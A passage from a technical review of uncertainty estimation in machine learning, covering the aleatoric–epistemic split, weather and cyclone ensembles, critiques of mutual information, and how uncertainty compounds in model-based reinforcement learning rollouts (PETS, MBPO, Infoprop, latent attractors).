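Training blurs the division further. An early stage fits the spread of the weights by an approximate Bayesian method, but the last stage adjusts the weights and the state perturbations together to improve the CRPS of the combined forecasts. If each source added an independent bell-curve error to a one-step forecast, a variance of 1 from the weights and 3 from the perturbations would score the same as 3 and 1, because only the total affects the score. Training on rollouts of up to four steps constrains the split somewhat, because a set of weights stays fixed during a rollout while the perturbations change.

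FGN shows how much the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" depend on a model's designers. Alet and colleagues describe its random vector as changing the network's weights, and they count the resulting spread as aleatoric. Hu and colleagues also vary a network's weights and tune the variation with the CRPS, but they count the spread as epistemic.

### What each source contributed to cyclone forecasts

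Hu and colleagues compared the two sources of uncertainty on 88 tropical cyclones from 2023. One ensemble used state perturbations and the other used different parameter sets, and both started from the same weather. For at least one start time, the state perturbations gave a lower track error in 69 cyclones, and the parameter sets gave a lower intensity error in 58.

The "at least one" criterion is easy to meet because forecasts started twice a day, which gave a cyclone that lasted several days several chances. If each comparison were a fair coin flip, a cyclone with two start times would meet the criterion 75% of the time, and one with four would meet it 94% of the time. The share of all start times at which each source did better would be stronger evidence.

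In 37 cyclones, both results held at the same start time. At those start times, the state perturbations had a 29% lower position error than the parameter sets. The parameter sets' advantage on intensity was much smaller. Their error was 3% lower for central pressure but 3% higher for wind speed, and their CRPS was 9% lower for pressure and nearly the same for wind. Hu and colleagues warn that these figures probably overstate the size of the pattern because the cases were chosen for showing it.

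The pattern is physically plausible. A cyclone's track depends largely on the winds around it, which the state perturbations change. Its intensity depends more on processes in its compact core, which a global model represents poorly. In forecasts of Typhoon Mawar started on 26 May 2023, the state perturbations showed the storm's eastward turn earlier than the parameter sets did.

For most forecast times, the parameter sets produced the wider spread of storm positions, but their tracks were less accurate, so the wider spread was not more useful. A forecaster needs the spread to include the tracks the storm could plausibly take, and the size of a variance component doesn't show whether it does.

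The comparison is some evidence that separating the sources can be useful, but it doesn't show that one source is chance and the other ignorance. The paper's figures label the state part "AU", the usual abbreviation for aleatoric uncertainty, but uncertainty about the current weather comes partly from a lack of measurements. Both parts can be reduced. Hu and colleagues suggest better observations for the state part and changes to the data, the network or its training for the model part.

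### Reducible by what?

The swerving-car example, where the car goes to −1 or +1 and the variance is 1, shows the same thing when an input is missing. Suppose the car's turn signal indicates the correct side 90% of the time, but the camera doesn't show it. No amount of extra footage from that camera would reduce the variance. A model that sees the signal would predict an average position of +0.8 or −0.8, which leaves a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. So for the same cars and drivers, the whole variance is irreducible if the camera has to stay the same, but 0.64 of it is reducible if someone can replace the camera with one that shows the signal.

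*JUCAL* (2026), a study of classifiers, likewise notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) concludes more generally that the boundary between randomness and lack of knowledge is "a modeling decision about where to stop refining" and not a property of the world. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) accepts this for a die, whose roll would be predictable with enough microscopic detail, but not for all of physics, because some theories have randomness in their basic laws. Even if such randomness exists, a model's aleatoric estimate can't distinguish it from unmeasured detail, which produces the same spread.

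In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many quantities. "Aleatoric" alone can mean the spread of outcomes in the training data, the spread in the test data, the average uncertainty within a set of models, or the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training data. These can all differ. For instance, the first two differ if drivers swerve less in the test recordings than in the training recordings.

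Bickford Smith and colleagues start instead from a decision and the loss it can lead to. A forecaster's uncertainty is the loss it expects from its best available action, and the reducible part is

uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after collecting more data.

An input's reducible uncertainty depends on the loss, how the model learns, and how new data is collected, so it is undefined until all three are specified.

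*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on how data is collected. In a driving version of its example, a model has recordings only from dry roads and must predict whether a car will skid on ice. The car either always skids on ice or never does, with equal probability, and its behavior on dry roads gives no clue. Under the most common measure, mutual information, the full 1 bit of uncertainty is epistemic, because someone who knew the car's type would have none. More dry-road recordings would not reduce this uncertainty, however many were added, but a single drive on ice would remove it. Uncertainty can therefore count as epistemic under the usual measure without meeting the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, which is that more training data removes it.

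If a small share η of new recordings came from icy roads, the expected uncertainty after n recordings would be (1 − η)ⁿ bits. With one icy recording in a thousand, it would still be 0.90 bits after 100 recordings and 0.37 bits after 1,000. A limited budget can therefore make it impractical to collect enough data to remove uncertainty that is reducible in principle.

New information can even turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty. Young proves this with two independent random bits, which are like two hidden coins, A and B. A forecaster has to predict B, and looking at A would not help. Then someone reports that the coins match. The chance that B is heads is still 50%, but looking at A would now reveal B. Measured by the mutual information between A and B, the whole bit of uncertainty about B has become epistemic.

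The choice of model matters as well. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, list seven schools of thought on aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and illustrate one conflict with a straight line fitted to curved data. More data will not remove the line's errors. These errors count as aleatoric if the term means what the best model of a given type cannot predict, but not if it means what no model could predict.

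Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) measured this effect in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, on a classification problem with known true probabilities. With 20,000 training examples, the predictions of networks with one or two hidden units were more uncertain than the true probabilities justified. Someone who checked only whether more data reduced the uncertainty would have mistaken the excess for noise, but it disappeared in wider networks.

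The table shows how the answer changes with what a developer may alter, using highway examples.

| Cause of the uncertainty | Do more recordings of the same kind reduce it? | What else reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Few recordings of emergency stops | Yes | Recording emergency stops on purpose |
| No recordings from icy roads | No | Recordings from icy roads |
| Turn signals missing from the picture | No | A camera that shows them |
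| Network too small for the task | No | A larger network |
| A driver who has not yet decided | No | Waiting |

Kirchhof and colleagues focus mainly on chatbots, which can ask for missing information. Someone may ask when the first Harry Potter film came out without saying in which country. The resulting uncertainty is irreducible from the question alone, but reducible if the chatbot may ask a follow-up question. They cite Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded in a 2009 engineering paper that labeling uncertainties as reducible or irreducible only communicates which ones a modeler intends to reduce.

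Sale, Kotelevskii, Panov and Hüllermeier defended the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in 2026. According to Alamri and colleagues, Sale's group accepts that the same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one setting and epistemic in another, depending on whether the setting allows more data, more inputs or a richer type of model. Sale's group thinks the critics have found faults in particular formulas and unstated assumptions, not in the distinction itself. Alamri and colleagues agree that the terms are meaningful once someone specifies what may change.

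This defence succeeds, but it gives up the claim that the distinction is only about the world, because the distinction now depends on which cameras a developer may install as well as on traffic. The two sides are then close to agreement, since Bickford Smith and colleagues also accept a split into reducible and irreducible parts once the loss, the learning method and the data collection are fixed.

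### Mutual information as a measure

Even after choosing a setting, we still have to measure the two parts. For models that output probabilities, the common measure of epistemic uncertainty is mutual information, which is the total entropy minus the average entropy within models. It is the entropy version of the between-model part. The table applies it to three beliefs about a coin's chance of heads, with entropies in bits.

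| Belief about the chance of heads | Total entropy | Average entropy within models | Mutual information | Variance between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Any value from 0 to 1, equally likely | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.083 |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

Kirchhof and colleagues use the last belief, that a coin has either two heads or two tails, to show that definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. Mutual information is at its maximum because the two possibilities give opposite predictions. A definition that counts possibilities gives a value near the minimum because only two remain. A definition based on how close an input is to the training data gives neither answer.

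Wimmer and colleagues made this objection formally in 2023, along with two others summarised in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026). Mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance, does not always increase when a belief becomes more spread out, and changes when a belief shifts without becoming wider. For example, it is 0.039 bits if the chance of heads could be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.043 bits if it could be anywhere between 0.45 and 0.85.

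Grünefeld and colleagues use the variance between models instead and say that it avoids these problems. It does give the same value, 0.013, for both ranges. But it is higher for the coin with two heads or two tails (0.25) than for the coin about which nothing is known (0.083), so it isn't highest under complete ignorance either.

Alamri and colleagues reply that mutual information measures how far the models' predictions lie from their average, not how many models remain. This is sensible to measure before flipping a coin, because one flip shows which kind of coin it is if it is known to have either two heads or two tails, but reveals little about the bias of a completely unknown coin. Wimmer and colleagues' objections therefore mainly concern what "epistemic" should mean.

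Bickford Smith and colleagues object, on more practical grounds, that mutual information can be a poor estimate of how much uncertainty more data will remove. The completely unknown coin from earlier has a mutual information of 0.28 bits, but enough flips will remove the full 1 bit of uncertainty if the coin has two heads and none if it is fair. The 0.28 bits is an average over all the coins the forecaster considers possible, so it can be far off for the actual coin. In simulations with simple models, the estimate was often inaccurate with few observations and improved as their number grew to 1,000.

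More data can also increase a model's uncertainty. In Alamri and colleagues' experiment, a network trained on few examples was overconfident. With more examples, its predictions became more accurate and its uncertainty rose towards the correct level. A developer who expected more data to reveal epistemic uncertainty by lowering total uncertainty would have missed the improvement.

### Estimates that rise and fall together

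The strongest evidence that randomness and lack of knowledge can't be measured separately in practice comes from benchmarks. Mucsányi and colleagues (2024), as reported by Kirchhof and colleagues, compared estimates of randomness (aleatoric uncertainty) and lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) for a wide range of methods, including deep ensembles. The rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.8 and 0.999. For an ensemble trained on ImageNet, ranking the images by either estimate gave almost the same order.

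Some correlation between the two measures is unavoidable in a classifier. If an ensemble gives a class an average probability of 0.99, the within-model and between-model variances for that class add up to 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, so both have to be small. Images that are blurry or ambiguous may also be rare in the training data, in which case both kinds of uncertainty really are high. An ensemble that predicts a mean and a variance for a car's position has no such limit, because its members can agree on a wide spread or each predict a narrow spread around a different position.

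These explanations don't account for everything Mucsányi and colleagues found. The aleatoric estimates detected out-of-distribution images about as well as the epistemic ones, and the epistemic estimates predicted where human labellers disagreed about as well as the aleatoric ones. If either estimate works equally well for both tasks, a user gains little from having both. Grünefeld and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Tomov and colleagues, in which epistemic estimates performed close to chance when the task contained substantial ambiguity.

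Randomness and lack of knowledge are hard to measure separately partly because a model has to learn how noisy outcomes are, and its estimate can be wrong. Kirchhof and colleagues quote work by Valdenegro-Toro and Mori, who found noise estimates unreliable on out-of-distribution inputs. Errors in the noise estimate are counted as aleatoric uncertainty, the part attributed to randomness, even though more data would correct them.

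Young shows that an ensemble's disagreement can also fail to reflect a lack of knowledge. In the icy-road example, the best prediction from dry-road data is a 50% chance of skidding. If training leads every member to that prediction, their disagreement is zero. Under the law of total variance, all of the uncertainty then counts as aleatoric, even though one drive on ice would remove it. In Young's experiments with networks trained to make the best prediction from whatever data they receive, disagreement shrank by a factor of about 1,000 while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed the same.

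When an ensemble instead fits one fixed dataset exactly, disagreement can be too large or too small. For a linear model, Young proves that

variance between members = α² × (length of the part of the input that the training data doesn't cover)².

Here α is the scale of the random starting weights. Doubling it quadruples the variance of the members' predictions for the sideways car, even though the data are the same. Disagreement is zero for inputs that the data cover completely, so it can still indicate a gap in the data, but its size depends partly on a setting the developer chose.

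The two estimates separate better when a model learns them from different information. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* with a text classifier called CREDENCE. Several small add-on networks predict aspects of a text, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and the variance of their outputs is the epistemic signal. A separate output learns to predict how much human annotators disagree, which is the aleatoric signal. The table shows results on restaurant reviews.

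| Method | Accuracy | Correlation of epistemic signal with errors | Correlation of aleatoric signal with annotators' uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 70.2% | 0.185 | 0.312 |
| Deep ensemble | 71.1% | 0.201 | 0.345 |
| CREDENCE | 68.2% | 0.251 | 0.742 |

CREDENCE's aleatoric signal matched the annotators far better than the ensemble's did, with correlations of 0.183 against 0.112 on posts labelled for emotion and 0.412 against 0.267 on posts labelled for hate speech. Its epistemic signal was only slightly better at finding errors. Mukherjee and colleagues credit the separate parts of the network, which they argue keep the two signals from collapsing into one. Separate parts can still learn the same ranking, though, and the labels showing how much people disagreed probably matter more.

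When several people judge the same text, their disagreement is directly visible. But if an input has only one recorded outcome, a large error could come from noise or from a bad model. Highway recordings and weather archives have this limitation because the same traffic or weather never occurs twice. A simulator can restart from the same state many times, so researchers can measure the real spread of outcomes and compare it with a model's aleatoric estimate.

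### Using the split to make decisions

Separating randomness from lack of knowledge can be useful even if the resulting estimates are inaccurate. The clearest case is choosing which data to collect. Depeweg and colleagues found that using the epistemic part to choose data helped on small problems. Bickford Smith and colleagues likewise found that choosing training examples by mutual information gave more accurate models than choosing them by total entropy.

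That result is surprising at first, because in the same experiments total entropy was the better estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that mutual information works because it tracks what the next observation will reveal about the model's weights, which is exactly what someone choosing the next example needs to know. Choosing examples by what they reveal about the predictions of interest can work even better, because some facts about the weights don't affect those predictions.

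Mukherjee and colleagues propose a different response for each combination of signals. The system handles a case itself when both signals are low, flags a need for more training data when only the epistemic signal is high, and passes the case to a person when only the aleatoric signal is high. When both are high, it gives no answer. These rules depend on the two signals ranking cases differently. With a rank correlation of 0.999, almost every case would fall into "both low" or "both high", and a single number would be enough.

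How useful the signals are also depends on the task. Grünefeld and colleagues used estimates of both kinds of uncertainty to predict whether language models had answered questions correctly. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the combined estimate scored 0.63 on questions with competing plausible answers, the best of the methods compared. It scored near chance on questions that tested factual recall.

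Kirchhof and colleagues criticize the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" but accept that they remain useful for training models and choosing data, as long as researchers define them and say what each estimate is for. They recommend starting from the task and then selecting whichever estimates help with it. One method they describe first checks whether an input is too far from the training data and then how uncertain the classifier is. It can reject the prediction at either step, and neither step has to be labelled aleatoric or epistemic.

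Some decisions don't require separating randomness from lack of knowledge. A driver who must decide now whether to brake needs only the overall chance that another car will enter the lane. If that chance is 10%, it doesn't matter whether the other driver is unpredictable or the model was trained on too few similar cars. The cause matters when there is time to wait for the other driver to commit, or to record more cars of that kind before training the next version of the model.

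## How uncertainty carries over many predicted steps

A model can predict each step almost correctly and still be far from the truth after a hundred steps. How far depends on whether the errors at successive steps add up or cancel, and the spread of the model's one-step forecasts does not show which will happen.

Suppose a model's forecast of a car's position gains an unknown error at each step, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. If the error is the same at every step, as it would be if the model had learned the accelerator's effect slightly wrong, the standard deviation after 25 steps is 25 × 0.1 = 2.5 metres. If the errors are independent, as they might be if gusts of wind caused them, they partly cancel. Their variances add up to 25 × 0.01 = 0.25, so the standard deviation is only 0.5 metres.

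The first kind of uncertainty grows in proportion to the number of steps and the second in proportion to its square root, so after 100 steps they are 10 metres and 1 metre. Many real cases lie in between. If the correlation between drifts is 0.9 for neighbouring steps and is multiplied by 0.9 for each further step between them, the uncertainty after 25 steps is about 1.75 metres.

### Keeping or redrawing the sampled model

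A rollout can use one ensemble member throughout or pick a new member at random for each step, and the same choice exists for dropout masks. If the members' drifts per step have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the spread after 25 steps is 2.5 metres when the member is kept and 0.5 metres when it is redrawn. Keeping the member represents epistemic uncertainty better, because the accelerator's effect is not known exactly but stays the same during the rollout. This also works when a member is too fast on straight roads and too slow in curves, since its error then changes with the road.

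A latent variable usually represents a new event, such as another driver's decision, so most models redraw it at each step. If it represents something lasting, such as how aggressively a driver behaves, it should stay fixed. The weather model FGN uses the same network throughout a forecast but draws a new random vector for each six-hour step.

### PETS

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, tested both choices in a planning system called PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling). Its model is an ensemble of five networks that each output a mean and a variance for the next state. Each network trains on its own random resample of the data. PETS chooses an action in four stages:

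1. It proposes many sequences of future actions.
2. For each sequence, it starts 20 simulated trajectories, called particles, from the current state. At every step, one of the networks predicts a bell curve for a particle's next state, and the particle moves to a random draw from that curve.
3. It averages the predicted reward over the particles, proposes new sequences similar to the best ones, and repeats this a few times.
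4. It carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the real result and plans again.

In the TS1 scheme, each particle gets a new randomly chosen network at every step, while in TS∞ it keeps the same network for the whole rollout. Both schemes draw fresh noise from the bell curve at each step. Chua and colleagues note that TS∞ reflects how the real dynamics stay the same over time. TS1 limits how far the particles separate, because none keeps a network long enough for that network's errors to compound.

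With TS∞, one can also use the law of total variance to split the variance at any future step into epistemic and aleatoric parts. This doesn't work with TS1 because each particle's path mixes several networks. With only four particles per network, the estimate of the epistemic part is too large on average, as in Pangu-Bayes.

The tests used four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, reaching with a robot arm, pushing an object, and running with a two-legged robot called the half-cheetah. PETS learned each task within 100 trials or 100,000 time steps. On the half-cheetah, it needed 1/8 as much data as Soft Actor-Critic and 1/125 as much as PPO, two leading methods that learn without a predictive model.

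The type of model mattered most. Ensembles with variance outputs did best on every task except the pole, followed closely by single networks with variance outputs and by ensembles without them. Single networks without variance outputs did worst. How uncertainty passed between steps made only a minor difference, even though keeping one network throughout and redrawing it at each step can give spreads that differ by a factor of five. This is probably because PETS replans after every real step, so its performance depends on ranking the next actions correctly and rarely on the exact spread 25 steps ahead. The results show that representing uncertainty helps planning, but they are weak evidence about which scheme gives the right long-range uncertainty.

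Spread did help when Chua and colleagues made the planning horizon too long. A model that gave a single prediction performed poorly on the half-cheetah because its planner relied on distant predictions that were mostly error. With PETS, the particles had separated so much by the distant steps that different action sequences had similar average rewards there, so the planner effectively ignored those steps.

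The variance outputs were unreliable on unfamiliar states, where they sometimes collapsed towards zero or grew without limit. Chua and colleagues restricted them to the range found in the training data. This stabilises the rollouts, but it leaves disagreement between the networks as the only signal that a state is very unfamiliar.

### Dropout masks over a whole rollout

Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen introduced the dropout counterpart, Deep PILCO, in 2016. According to *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2023), Deep PILCO runs a set of particles through the network with different dropout masks. It then fits a single bell curve to all the predicted states and draws new particles from that curve for the next step, a procedure called moment matching.

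If half the particles swerve left and half swerve right, many of the new particles land in the middle. Moment matching also breaks the link between a mask and its earlier errors. In the drift example, a particle whose mask pushes it forward would normally keep getting further ahead. After the redraw, its position no longer depends on its mask, so the drifts add up as if they were independent. The spread after 25 steps is 0.5 metres, even if every particle keeps its mask.

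Moment matching worked well on small problems. Deep PILCO learned to swing up the pole in about 2,000 time steps, as quickly as PETS. Deep PILCO's developers suggested that the bell curve helps by smoothing the objective. In PETS's tests, moment matching was competitive on simple tasks but unreliable on the half-cheetah.

Huang and colleagues' system, DPETS, combines dropout with PETS's particles. Drawing new dropout masks for every prediction made the uncertainty fluctuate even where the network had plenty of data, so DPETS draws a fixed pool of masks at the start of each episode and samples only from that pool. Each particle keeps the same network and mask throughout a rollout. DPETS also trains on two consecutive steps. The network's prediction for the first step becomes its input for the second, and the loss penalizes errors in both, which discourages errors that grow when the model runs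 on its own output.

DPETS removes outcome noise from its long-range forecasts because Huang and colleagues found that the noise made the spread grow too quickly and harmed planning. The remaining spread reflects gaps in what the model has learned, so it would mislead someone who needs to know how far real gusts could push the car. On a real robot arm, DPETS achieved more than twice the average reward of related model-based methods and used 99% less data than model-free methods. These results reflect all of its changes together, so they don't show how much the fixed pool of masks contributed.

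### Compounding error and short rollouts

So far, each error has simply added to the position. In many systems, the size of an error also affects how the next step changes it. Suppose that every step multiplies the existing error by *a* and then adds 0.1 metres. After T steps the error is

0.1 × (aᵀ − 1)/(a − 1).

If each predicted step multiplies the existing error by *a* and adds another 0.1 metres, an error that starts at zero reaches 9.8 metres after 25 steps when *a* = 1.1, but only 0.93 metres when *a* = 0.9. *a* is above 1 for a pole balanced on its end, where a small tilt leads to a larger one, and below 1 for a pendulum that settles at the bottom. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) notes that long rollouts are especially fragile when objects make contact, since a tiny error in position can decide whether a hand grasps a cup or misses it.

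Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, calculated how much these errors could mislead a policy. If the model's distribution over next states differs from the real one by at most δ at each step, the distributions after t steps differ by at most tδ. Here the difference is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Adding this up over a rollout gives a limit on how much the model can overestimate a policy's total reward. If the policy behaves exactly like the one that collected the data, the limit is

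2γ r_max ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the model's error per step, r_max is the largest reward per step, and γ is the factor by which each later step counts for less. With ε = 0.01, r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 198. The total reward can be at most 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1, so even a model with an error of 1% per step comes with no useful guarantee.

Model-based policy optimization (MBPO) keeps rollouts short to limit how far prediction errors build up. It starts each rollout from a real recorded state, runs the model for k steps and adds the predicted steps to the policy's training data. Many short rollouts from different states can together cover a long task. MBPO uses an ensemble of seven networks and randomly picks one to predict each step.

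Janner and colleagues derived a second limit for rollouts of length k. The best length under this limit was k = 0, which means not using the model, because they had assumed that the model's error rises quickly as the policy changes. They then measured a slower rise, especially with more training data. When they used the measured rate in the formula, short rollouts became worthwhile.

On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule increased the rollout length k from 1 to 15 steps during training. Single-step rollouts already gave much of the benefit. The model was still fairly accurate over 200 steps, but training on rollouts of that length worked less well, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. On a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 steps as Soft Actor-Critic did after 3 million.

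Short rollouts also left the policy little room to exploit the model. On Hopper, rewards in the model correlated highly with rewards in the simulator, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate the real reward. But if an action leads to a crash at step 40, a 15-step rollout misses it, and the policy has to rely on a learned estimate of later rewards. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that success with short rollouts is therefore not evidence of safety over longer periods.

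### Stopping when uncertainty rises

A fixed rollout length is also wasteful, because a model may be reliable for 100 steps from one state and for only two from another. Later methods use the uncertainty to decide when to end a rollout. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) developed one such method, Infoprop, in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, after finding that rollouts that redraw ensemble members look more random than the real system.

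The table extends the drift example to show why. Gusts now also move the real car by a random amount at each step, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The model includes gusts of this size but not the constant drift.

| Trajectories | Spread after 25 steps |
|---|---|
| Real car, many runs | 0.50 m |
| Ensemble, member redrawn at each step | 0.71 m |
| Ensemble, member kept throughout | 2.55 m |
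| Merged forecast without disagreement | 0.50 m |

Real runs share the same drift and differ only in their gusts, which produce a spread of 0.50 metres. A policy trained in the model should face that much randomness, so redrawing the ensemble member gives too much. Estimating how far the forecast could be from the truth requires a spread of 2.55 metres, and redrawing gives far less than that.

Infoprop is designed to reproduce the spread of the real runs. At each step it merges the members' forecasts into one bell curve, giving more weight to members that predict less noise and leaving out the disagreement between their means. It records this disagreement separately because the merged forecast could be wrong. It then treats a sample from the ensemble as a noisy observation of what the real system would have done. If the members agree, the sample determines the real outcome exactly and no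 information is lost. If the disagreement has the same variance as the noise, half of the noise variance remains unexplained.

The rollout stops when the information lost in one step exceeds a limit, or when the total lost since the start exceeds a separate limit. The second rule stops rollouts in which many small losses have added up, even though no single step exceeded the first limit.

On Hopper, these rules allowed consistent rollouts of up to 100 steps, compared with 11 under MBPO's schedule at the same stage of training and a maximum of 10 with an earlier method from the Infoprop group. Policies trained with Infoprop matched or beat those of the earlier method on several tasks and clearly beat MBPO's, but training was unstable on a simulated humanoid. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the longer rollouts changed the policy's training data too quickly and that other parts of the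 system overfitted.

Infoprop assumes that the ensemble's average forecast is unbiased in the region where it uses the model. An error that all members share violates this assumption and adds nothing to the recorded loss. If every member adds 0.1 metres of forward error at each step, the rollout is 2.5 metres off after 25 steps, and neither rule stops it.

Rollouts can also be stopped at other stages when uncertainty is too high. Zymla and colleagues did this while training the predictive model. *Intercepting the Future* (2026) presents AHEAD, a robot system that draws several latent trajectories and stops predicting when their variance passes a threshold, or after ten steps. It predicts further ahead for smooth motion than for the scatter after a collision. But all of AHEAD's trajectories come from one trained model, so their variance may be small even on an unfamiliar input.

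In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) used ensemble disagreement to exclude unreliable rollouts from policy training. Their method did better than earlier ones in driving, robot control and video games. It assumes that disagreement stays high when a rollout has gone wrong, but another 2026 study casts doubt on this assumption for a common type of latent model.

### When disagreement falls as the error grows

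In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on recurrent state space models, the type behind the Dreamer agents. They used one version with Gaussian latent variables and one with categorical ones. They trained models five times on each of four simulated control tasks (a pole on a cart, a running cheetah, a hopping robot and a walking robot).

The researchers trained five additional networks to predict the next latent state and used their disagreement as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. For each training run, they sampled 1,000 starting states and ran 50-step rollouts from them. They chose the ten states in these rollouts with the lowest disagreement as familiar starts and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar starts, then ran ten new 50-step rollouts from each.

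To measure the true error, they trained a decoder that converts a latent state into the positions of the robot's body parts. They replayed each rollout's actions in the simulator from the same starting position and compared the real positions with the decoded ones. Adding the decoder barely affected the agents' performance.

The error grew during the rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starts, but disagreement did not. It stayed low and steady from familiar starts. From unfamiliar starts, it began high and quickly fell to the same level, while the predicted body moved further from the real one. Both versions of the model behaved this way.

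For comparison, the researchers gave the model a new camera image before each one-step prediction. Its error then stayed low from familiar starting points, and from unfamiliar ones it fell as the images corrected the latent state. The model had therefore learned to predict single steps reasonably well, but it failed when it had to continue from its own predictions.

Across 1,000 random starts per training run, the rollouts also systematically predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. With new images at each step, the reward predictions were accurate. MBPO, by contrast, tends to underestimate rewards. Overestimating them is more dangerous, since a policy that trains on such rollouts may learn that its mistakes have no consequences.

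### The proposed attractor

Berger and colleagues suggest that the familiar latent states act as an attractor, a region that pulls in nearby trajectories. The model was trained on many transitions between familiar states, so its predictions from an unfamiliar state tend to lead back to them, even if the real robot would not return to them.

A small example shows how this can hide an error. Suppose that familiar states lie around 0 and a real system starts at 10 and stays there. The model halves the state at each step, predicting 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and the variance between the ensemble's members is proportional to the squared distance from 0. After five steps, the model predicts 0.31, the variance is about 0.1% of its starting value, and the error has grown from 0 to 9.69. The members' agreement about what happens next is justified near 0, but it does not show whether the real system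 is anywhere near 0.

The same mechanism could explain the high rewards. A trained policy spends most of its time doing the task well, so most of the familiar states have high rewards. If a rollout begins with a stumbling robot and drifts towards smooth running, the model will predict the rewards for running.

To look for the attractor, Berger and colleagues projected the latent states onto two dimensions and drew arrows showing the model's average movement from each area. On all four tasks, rollouts from unfamiliar starts moved into the main flow of familiar transitions. The team also mapped an Infoprop ensemble that predicts physical quantities such as joint angles and speeds. From an unfamiliar start, the ensemble's predictions became unstable and the disagreement among them stayed high. Such growing errors are easier to detect because they carry the rollout away from the training data.

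Berger and colleagues describe the maps as observations rather than definitive findings. The maps for the latent models come from the best training run for each task and show only two dimensions. The physical-state model controlled a similar robot in a different simulator task, so the setups being compared differ in more than the type of model. The researchers have no formal account of the attractor, and they did not test other families of latent models.

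Disagreement may have fallen partly because of how the starts were chosen. The unfamiliar starts were the moments with the highest disagreement in a large set of rollouts, and disagreement usually falls after such extremes, even without an attractor. This cannot explain why the error grew from those starts, or why disagreement stayed flat from familiar starts while the error grew.

Some of the measured error might come from the decoder rather than from the predicted motion. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) points out that standard training teaches a decoder to interpret only latent states close to real observations, so it can fail on the states a long rollout reaches. But if the attractor explanation is right, the rollouts end in familiar latent states, where the decoder should work well.

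Infoprop's running total might still flag some of these rollouts, because early disagreement stays in the total after the current value has fallen. Comparing whole trajectories might also help. In this experiment, one model generated each rollout, and the five extra networks only predicted the next step from the states it reached. If five complete models each ran their own rollout, they could reach visibly different states. But because they would share their training data, they could also all drift to the same familiar states, and their agreement would again be misleading.

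### Training the variance to grow

Wan, Gan and Zhan (2026), in *Learning to Be Uncertain*, make uncertainty increase with the horizon more directly, by adding a loss term that encourages the predicted variance to grow with distance into the future. They train an ensemble on videos without recorded actions to predict frames at randomly chosen distances ahead. After further training for control, the model outperformed earlier methods on three sets of simulated robot tasks.

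This would correct one fault that Berger and colleagues found, which is that predicted uncertainty stays flat when a rollout starts from a familiar state. A forecast 50 steps ahead would at least look less certain than one a single step ahead. But the change might not detect a rollout that has fallen into an attractor. Suppose two rollouts both have a predicted standard deviation of 3 metres at step 30, but one is off by half a metre and the other by six. A variance that depends only on the number of steps gives no reason to distrust the second rollout more than the first.

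The variance can be used to detect the failure only if it is larger for bad rollouts than for good ones of the same length. The extra loss term does not ensure this on unfamiliar inputs, because it only acts on the training videos. Uncertainty also shouldn't always grow with the number of predicted steps. For example, a car approaching a red light may brake early or late, but ten seconds later it will almost certainly be stopped at the line. As with the driving penalty, good results on control tasks don't show that the variance matches the errors.

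Another reason predicting a distant frame directly may help is that the model doesn't feed its own forecasts back in, so they can't drift toward an attractor step by step. A direct forecast could still favour familiar outcomes, and a controller that tries out different actions usually needs the steps in between.

### Testing other latent models

Berger and colleagues suspect that the attractor comes from the variational training of these models. If so, better uncertainty estimates alone would not remove it. Researchers could check this by running the same test on latent models trained differently, such as TD-MPC2, which does not reconstruct images, and DINO-WM, which predicts the features of a pre-trained image network. An ensemble that predicts physical states, trained on the same recordings of the same robots, would provide the missing comparison.

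The unfamiliar starts should be chosen independently of the signal under test, for example by removing all recordings of certain poses before training and starting the rollouts from those poses. The model and the simulator would then follow the same fixed sequence of actions. At each step, one would record the error in the robot's position and three versions of the signal: the current disagreement, its running total, and the spread between complete models that each run their own rollout. A useful signal would rank the rollouts by their error at a given step. A correlation across all steps could be high merely because the signal and the error both grow with time.

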